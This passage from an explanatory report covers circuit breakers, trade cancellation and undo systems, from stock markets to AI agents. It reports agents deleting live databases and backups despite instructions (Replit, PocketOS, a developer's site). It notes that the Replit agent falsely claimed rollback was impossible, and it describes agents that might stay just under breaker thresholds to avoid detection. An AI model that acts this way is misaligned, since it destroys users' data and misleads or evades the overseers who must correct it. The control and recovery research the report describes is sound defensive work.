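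A guardrail triggered by falling prices would largely duplicate the existing breakers, which respond the same way whether people or AI agents are selling. A guardrail aimed at agents would need to measure something else, such as how many agents are placing the same trade at once. Exchanges would then have to know which orders come from agents. The EU already requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but whoever operates the guardrail would need such records in time to act.

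Similar agents could also make a pause less effective. The E-mini recovered because some traders decided during or just after the five-second pause that the price was too low. If most of the traders were agents built on the same model and reading the same news, they might make the same decision after the pause as before it. A longer pause would help only if it allowed time for new information to arrive, such as a company's denial of a false report, or for people who judged the price differently to step in.

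The Bank of England is experimenting with simulations to study which features of an agent's design lead to herding. It is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Breeden said the work could also explore whether markets that use agents are resilient enough, and whether an agent's goals could include public policy aims.

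### Tiered circuit breakers for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers a future in which many specialised agents trade services and together become far more capable than any one of them. It proposes keeping such agents in a controlled marketplace, separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, with circuit breakers as one of several layers of protection.

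Their breakers would respond in tiers. At the lowest tier, the marketplace would raise the cost of transactions or limit the request rate for particular agents or one part of the market. At the highest, it would pause all non-essential activity by agents. The paper suggests several indicators in addition to general measures of risk and volatility. The table lists three of them, with errors each might catch and errors each might miss.

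| Indicator | An error it could catch | An error it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A rapid rise in transactions between agents | Two agents that keep placing orders with each other in a loop | One payment to the wrong account |
| One group of agents taking an unusual share of resources | Copies of an agent using up the available computing power | A group that does harm with few resources |
| The rate at which agents create new tools | Agents quickly writing and sharing untested programs | Harm done with a tool they already had |

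The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters what a breaker measures. The agents acted slowly, so a breaker that measured speed would probably not have tripped. Message counts would have been more useful, but only with the right baseline. The agents' message board received about seven messages a minute in its first three hours, which would be normal in a marketplace of thousands of agents.

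Capable agents may also learn where the thresholds are. Tomašev and colleagues expect them to stay just below any fixed limit, for example by spreading out a burst of transactions. If a breaker triggers at 1,000 transactions a minute, an agent that wants to make 5,000 can send 990 a minute and finish in just over five minutes. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend that the marketplace change its thresholds over time and keep them hidden from the agents.

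Stock exchanges publish their thresholds. Keeping them secret would weaken the magnet effect, because nobody can race towards a limit they don't know. But the CFTC and SEC found in 2010 that uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel made some firms less willing to trade. Businesses that rely on agents would likewise find it harder to plan if their work could stop for reasons they could not know in advance.

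The proposal would also keep the market from resuming full operation until someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it, so a pause could last for hours or days. This would avoid repeated reopenings like those of August 2015. However, investigators would be under pressure because every business that depends on the agents would be waiting for them, and someone would have to decide beforehand which activity is essential enough to continue.

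Outside a controlled marketplace, an agent paused on one platform could continue on another, much as orders for Accenture shares moved in 2010 to exchanges that had not slowed trading. Tomašev and colleagues propose registering every agent under a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, which would make it possible to pause all of the agent's activity. Nobody runs such a register for agents on the open internet.

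The Bank of England's idea and the DeepMind design are both proposals, with no field evidence that they work on real agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". The trading simulation described earlier tested limits on individual agents. Zhang's fallback to human approval, which used a loss threshold for one agent, never triggered.

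A business can add automatic pauses to its own agents with ordinary software. Suppose its customer service agents normally issue 40 refunds an hour. The payment software could hold all further refunds for 15 minutes and page an employee whenever the count passes 120 in an hour. If refunds average $50, the agents can pay out at most $6,000 in that hour before the hold begins.

The software then needs a rule for what happens if nobody answers the page. In a stock market, other traders have a financial reason to use the pause, so ending it after a fixed time is reasonable. Inside the business, only the staff can find the fault, and refunds that restart automatically after 15 minutes may be as wrong as before. The hold should continue until someone has looked into the problem, unless the delay would hurt customers more than the error would hurt the business.

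## Undoing what was done

Stopping a system prevents new errors but doesn't correct the old ones. The operator can cancel an action, so that everyone involved treats it as if it had never happened. It can do a rollback, which restores an earlier state from a stored copy. Or it can take a compensating action, a new action that offsets one it cannot erase.

Suppose a shop's AI agent refunds $500 to the wrong customer and marks that customer's order as returned. While the payment is still pending, the shop can cancel the refund. Restoring last night's copy of the order records removes the false return, but it also erases every genuine order placed since then and doesn't reverse the refund. Once the customer has the $500, the shop can only compensate for the error by asking for the money back or deducting it from a later refund.

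Even a successful rollback of Knight's software would have left the shares in its account, so the firm depended on the exchanges cancelling the trades or on closing the positions with further trades.

### Six stocks out of 154

On the afternoon of 1 August 2012, the NYSE cancelled trades in six stocks. KCUR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* quotes the notice, which covered only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30 percent above or below the day's opening price. Mondo Visione published the cut-off price for each stock, from which the opening price can be calculated.

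| Stock | NYSE cancelled trades at | Implied opening price |
|---|---|---|
| Wizzard Software | $4.68 or more | $3.60 |
| China Cord Blood | $3.22 or more | $2.48 |
| American Reprographics | $5.71 or more | $4.39 |
| Quicksilver Resources | $5.91 or more | $4.55 |
| E-House | $3.30 or less | $4.71 |
| Reaves Utility Income Fund (rights to buy new shares) | $0.0497 or less | $0.07 |

The six stocks in which the NYSE cancelled trades all opened below $5. Knight's orders also hit General Electric, Citigroup and Ford, but the NYSE cancelled no trades in them. Even in the six stocks, it cancelled only some trades. It voided any purchase Knight made of Wizzard shares at $14, but Knight had to keep any it bought at $4.60, a dollar above the opening price.

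### The rules on clearly erroneous trades

US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, one whose price is so far from the market that it must be a mistake. An exchange compares the price of the trade with a reference price, usually that of the last trade before it. In September 2010, the SEC approved the version of the rules that introduced the 30 percent threshold (Federal Register, 2010).

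| Event | Exchange may cancel trades this far from the reference price |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 stocks | 10% for stocks up to $25, 5% from $25 to $50, 3% above $50 |
| 5 to 19 stocks | 10% |
| 20 stocks or more | 30% |

If a faulty program buys a single $60 stock, the exchange can cancel purchases at $61.80 or more. If the same program buys 20 stocks, the exchange can cancel purchases of that stock only at $78 or more. An error that spreads further therefore leaves the firm with more of its bad trades. Knight's error involved 154 stocks, so the 30 percent threshold applied, although at least 37 of them had moved by more than 10 percent.

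Separate thresholds apply after a single-stock circuit breaker trips. A few trades can still go through before every exchange has stopped trading the stock, and the exchanges cancel those at least 10, 5 or 3 percent beyond the price that triggered the pause, with the threshold again depending on the stock's price.

The thresholds were a response to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The old rules set minimum price differences but let exchanges choose a higher threshold after the event. On 6 May they chose 60 percent, so a trader who had bought at 59 percent below the earlier price kept the shares, but one who had bought at 60 percent below lost them. Nobody could have known the cutoff when trading. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the percentage delayed the announcement of which trades would stand.

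The new rules removed the exchanges' freedom to choose the percentage threshold for cancelling trades in events involving five or more stocks. They let an exchange depart from the thresholds when its own system malfunctions, but not when a user's does, so Knight's faulty router did not allow the NYSE to cancel more trades.

Cancelling a trade takes something from the other party, who may have done nothing wrong. Suppose a trader bought 10,000 Wizzard shares at $4.60 that morning and sold them to Knight seconds later at $4.70, for a profit of $1,000. The NYSE cancels the sale, because $4.70 is above the cut-off, but the purchase stands. The trader now owns 10,000 shares that cost $46,000 and are worth $36,000 at the opening price.

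Several firms raised this problem in 2010 and proposed that exchanges adjust the price of a trade instead of cancelling it. Getco argued that if traders did not know which of their trades would stand, they would trade less in volatile markets, when they were needed. Knight also supported price adjustments and preferred broad principles to numerical thresholds. In 2012 the NYSE applied a fixed threshold to Knight's trades, and in 2013 Knight merged with Getco.

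The SEC kept cancellation but reserved it for trades at prices so far from the market that both parties should have known something might be wrong. This limit is defensible. Someone who sells Wizzard shares at four times the previous night's price has reason to suspect a mistake, but someone who sells General Electric a few cents above its last price does not.

Goldman Sachs fared better a year later. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error turned some of its contingent options orders into live ones, all priced at $1, and about 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the open. According to the SEC, the options exchanges later cancelled many of these trades or adjusted their prices. Themis Trading, a brokerage firm, contrasted this with Knight, whose trades had to stand. The difference is probably partly because $1 was far from the value of many of the options, which made the mistake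 obvious from the price alone, whereas most of Knight's trades looked like ordinary business.

### Why settlement gave Knight no time

In 2012, US share trades settled three business days after they were made, when buyers and sellers exchanged the shares and the money. Knight's trades of Wednesday 1 August were therefore due to settle on Monday 6 August, but this delay did not give Knight the right to call them off.

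The three days between trade and settlement gave Knight no right to withdraw, because a trade binds both sides at execution. Settlement only carries out that contract. A seller who agreed to a price of $10 at 9:40 on Wednesday was entitled to that price from then on, and may have used the expected money to buy something else a minute later. The three days did give Knight time to find the cash, and it agreed to a rescue on the Sunday before settlement.

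There is also an economic reason for binding trades at once. Imagine that a buyer could cancel any purchase within 45 minutes. Buyers would keep the shares that rose and cancel the ones that fell, at the sellers' expense. Take a $50 share whose price typically moves by 2 percent in a day. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, and a trading day has 390 minutes, so in 45 minutes the price typically moves by:

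2% × √(45 / 390) ≈ 0.7%

If the price is equally likely to rise or fall and its changes follow a normal distribution, the right to cancel is worth about 0.4 times that move, or 14 cents a share. Sellers would have to charge for it, and the gap between buying and selling prices in a large company's shares is often only a cent or two. A general right to undo trades would make every correct trade more expensive to help with a few wrong ones.

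### Selling the position

Knight therefore had to compensate by selling the shares it had bought and buying back those it had sold short. The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012) reprints Knight's statement of 2 August, one day after the accident, that it had traded out of the entire position.

Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's shares at a discount. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues noted that such a sale would free up capital, but they did not give the size of the discount. The sale probably also explains how Knight could get rid of billions of dollars of shares so quickly.

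The buyer demands a discount for taking on the risk that the shares will fall in price. Suppose a firm holds $100 million of unwanted shares and a buyer offers $97 million for all of them. The firm can accept and lose $3 million for certain, or it can sell gradually over two weeks. Selling gradually may cost only $1 million in trading, but the firm bears any fall in the price until it finishes. A well-capitalised firm might reasonably choose to sell gradually, but Knight was already short of capital and could not take that risk.

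Compensation rid Knight of its unwanted shares but did not return the firm to its condition at 9:29. Knight had lost money on the trades, and selling the shares put pressure on the prices other investors were trading at.

### Building a window in advance

Share trading leaves almost no time to reverse an action, but many other activities can leave more. A designer can lengthen R, the time an action stays reversible, by delaying when it becomes final. The delay only helps if it is longer than the time people need to notice the error and respond.

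A holding period delays an action for a fixed time before it takes full effect. Gmail, for instance, can hold outgoing messages for up to 30 seconds. That is long enough for a person who notices a typo on pressing "send", but too short for an agent whose messages a manager reviews once a day. A period set in calendar time can also include less working time than it appears to. A deletion that becomes final after 48 hours gives staff two working days to reverse it if it happens on a Tuesday, and perhaps none if it happens on a Friday evening.

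In staged commitment, the operator releases an action in growing portions and checks the results of each before releasing the next. Suppose an agent has prepared 10,000 refunds of $50 each, one percent of them are wrong, and the business releases them in four stages.

| Refunds released so far | Money paid out so far | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | 10% |
| 110 | $5,500 | 67% |
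| 1,110 | $55,500 | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | Almost 100% |

If every refund were wrong, the first check would find the error after $500 in refunds. If one percent were wrong, the second or third check would probably find it, provided the checker examines every refund and recognises a wrong one. If each of the three checks takes an hour, customers in the last group wait three hours longer.

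Rollout stages without a meaningful check add only delay. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but the orders that could reveal the server it had missed did not arrive until 1 August.

An agent can also work on drafts that take effect later. It might edit a copy of a website that goes live at six in the evening, so that staff can reject changes during the day. This works well for price lists and reports but badly for conversations. If each e-mail waits ten minutes before it goes out, an exchange in which the agent sends six messages takes an hour longer.

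With backups, by contrast, the action takes effect at once and the operator can reverse it afterwards. Backups have to be out of the agent's reach, for example in a separate account that the agent cannot access, with a retention period that nobody can shorten. A backup restores only what existed when the system made it, so with nightly backups, a deletion at 5 p.m. loses the day's work. Many databases can reduce that loss by also keeping a log of every change, which lets staff rebuild the data as it stood a minute before the error. The log slows normal work very little, but it needs storage space, and staff have to practise restoring the data to know that the process works.

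### When agents delete live data

Deleting data is the type of agent error for which these protections matter most, and people have reported several cases since 2025.

| Case | What the agent deleted | Time taken | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies | Seconds, according to the agent | The data |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database and its backups | 9 seconds | The data, apparently all of it |
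| A developer's website, July 2026 | The contents of all 22 database tables | About 10 minutes | Most of the data |
| A Swedish television series, reported in October 2026 | The finished edit of a season | Not reported | Only the raw footage, which the agent had not deleted |

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing it when the agent deleted his live database, though he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

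PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database with one request to Railway, which hosted the data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Railway kept the backups on the same storage volume, so the request destroyed them too. PocketOS's newest remaining copy was three months old, and staff began rebuilding records by hand. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* put the outage at 30 hours.

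Three days after the deletion, Railway told PocketOS that it had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails. These copies probably made the recovery possible. PocketOS could not have restored them itself and at first believed the data was gone.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to change their minds, but when a program sent the request directly, as the agent did, the deletion was immediate and final. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request. Delaying a deletion usually causes little trouble, since the customer rarely needs the storage space back that day, though it is a drawback for someone who needs to erase leaked data quickly.

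The recovery restored the records but did not undo the disruption of the days without them, when some rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's Reddit post about the July 2026 case. Its Russian title quotes the agent's admission that it had destroyed the database. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands without approval. The agent used a tool that compares database designs by emptying a temporary "shadow" database and rebuilding one of the designs there, but it gave the tool the live database's address as the shadow. Like Knight's reused flag, an instruction that was harmless on one system was destructive on another.

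The agent noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer. By then the site had lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were also gone because the tool rebuilt the database from an outdated design that did not include them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and copies elsewhere, but still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

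The most recent case is also the least certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relays a report in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to re-edit the season from raw footage. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave the agent permission to delete files it didn't need to touch.

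These reports don't show how often agents delete data, because people are more likely to publish a dramatic loss than a quick recovery. In the reported cases, speed made little difference to the outcome. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds and got it back, while the television editors lost months of work because they had no second copy. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the people affected also had wrong information about whether recovery was possible. So an operator needs to know before an accident which copies exist, who can restore them and how long that takes, and should not rely on the agent's answer.

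### Undo systems for agents

Researchers are building software that makes an agent's work behave like a database transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which sits between the agent and its tools and treats a whole task as a single transaction.

When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon applies the change to a separate copy, the shadow state, which only the agent can see. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service, Cordon holds the request in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting requests and the information they came from. If they pass, it copies the changes to the real files and releases the requests. If not, it discards the changes and requests.

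Checking the whole task matters because each step can look harmless on its own. In one example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a password-like key, summarises them and drafts a message to colleagues. The message may not contain the key in its original form, but Cordon has recorded that the message derives from the logs and can hold it back.

Chen and colleagues tested the rollback on five prepared failures, three times each. They compared it with commands in Git, which programmers commonly use to track versions of files. After each rollback they checked whether the task could continue.

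| Method | Median time to roll back | Differences left behind (median) | Tasks that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.2 milliseconds | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 11.0 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.3 milliseconds | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.7 milliseconds | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's simpler commands left behind new, untracked files. The fullest cleanup removed them, but did not restore file permissions that the agent had changed. Including the failed step and the check afterwards, Cordon took 179 milliseconds and Git took 100 to 111. Cordon was slower because it does more work in advance, but neither delay would matter to a person.

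Approvals add more delay. In 45 risky tasks, approving every request raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, or 23 percent. The increase was small only because the approvals in the test came within seconds, whereas the operator of the trading agent AllPath took a median of 8.8 hours to approve a request. Cordon also stopped a forbidden effect in all 45 tasks, while a set of existing defences did so in 14. However, Chen and colleagues designed the tasks themselves, so this result is weak evidence of how Cordon handles errors they did not foresee.

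Other systems let actions take effect and reverse them later. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes a compensating action for each step when it plans a task. If it has booked a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a list of the actions taken, and a separate undo agent works back through the list if a measure of severity worsens. *POLAR* objects that people can examine these recovery steps only after the system has carried them out. Cancelling a booking may also incur a fee, much as Knight had to sell its positions to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

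### When the agent does not know what it has done

Undoing an agent's actions requires knowing which ones took effect, and sometimes the agent can't tell. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent treats the request as failed and repeats it, the customer pays twice. Power Peg went wrong in a similar way. Its code kept sending child orders because it never received the information that an order was complete.

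*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from a lost confirmation. Each task was run twice, once normally and once with the confirmation lost, and a recovery counted only if the agent finished the task with no missing or duplicate actions. The main test used 12 tasks and two small open models. The agents completed 83.5 percent of the normal runs. Where they had succeeded normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7 percent of cases. Agents that just tried again caused duplicates in 53 percent of trials.

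Newer commercial models did no better. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents that only retried recovered in 21.5 percent of the cases where they had succeeded under normal conditions, and they duplicated actions in 58 percent of all trials.

The most effective remedy was the idempotency key, which works outside the model. An agent can attach this label to a request and reuse it when repeating the request. A service that recognises the key carries out the action once and ignores the repeats. Only three of the 12 services in the test supported such keys, and with the commercial models recovery rose to just 33 percent. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, recovery rose to 97 percent, with no duplicates.

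On four tasks where a fault struck halfway through a change, repeating the request never worked, with or without a key. Checking the state of the system before trying again recovered 26 percent of cases, all of them in one task, where the check showed that the first half of the work was already complete. In another task, the check worked but the agent had no way to remove a leftover lock on the files. The tests used simulated services, few tasks and one fault at a time, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real businesses.

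### What agents cannot take back

Sah and colleagues classify actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Their comparison leaves out restoring from a saved copy, partly because nobody can copy an outside payment or cloud service and restore it later. An agent's undo system therefore covers only what its operator controls.

An action can be undone only until it leaves the operator's systems. Cordon can cancel a message that is still in its outbox, but once the message is sent, Cordon can only keep a record to help people repair the damage.

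| Action | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an e-mail | Delete it | Send a correction |
| Disclosing a password | Block the message | Change the password |
| Disclosing medical records | Block the message | Warn the people affected |
| Paying money | Cancel the payment | Ask the recipient to return it |

The owner of a leaked password can change it, but a patient cannot change a diagnosis, and nobody can make a reader forget it.

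A mistaken payment is only partly reversible, because the recipient can return the money but may refuse. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some returned their share, but others kept about $500 million. A judge ruled in February 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court overturned the decision in September 2022. No software undo could have shortened the dispute, but holding the payment for an hour while a second person checked it against the intended amount might have prevented it.

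Purchases and gifts of goods can also be hard to undo. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Those sums were small enough to write off. For an agent with a larger budget, the operator could allow free price changes, since the agent can change prices back, but require a person to approve each purchase or gift above a set value.
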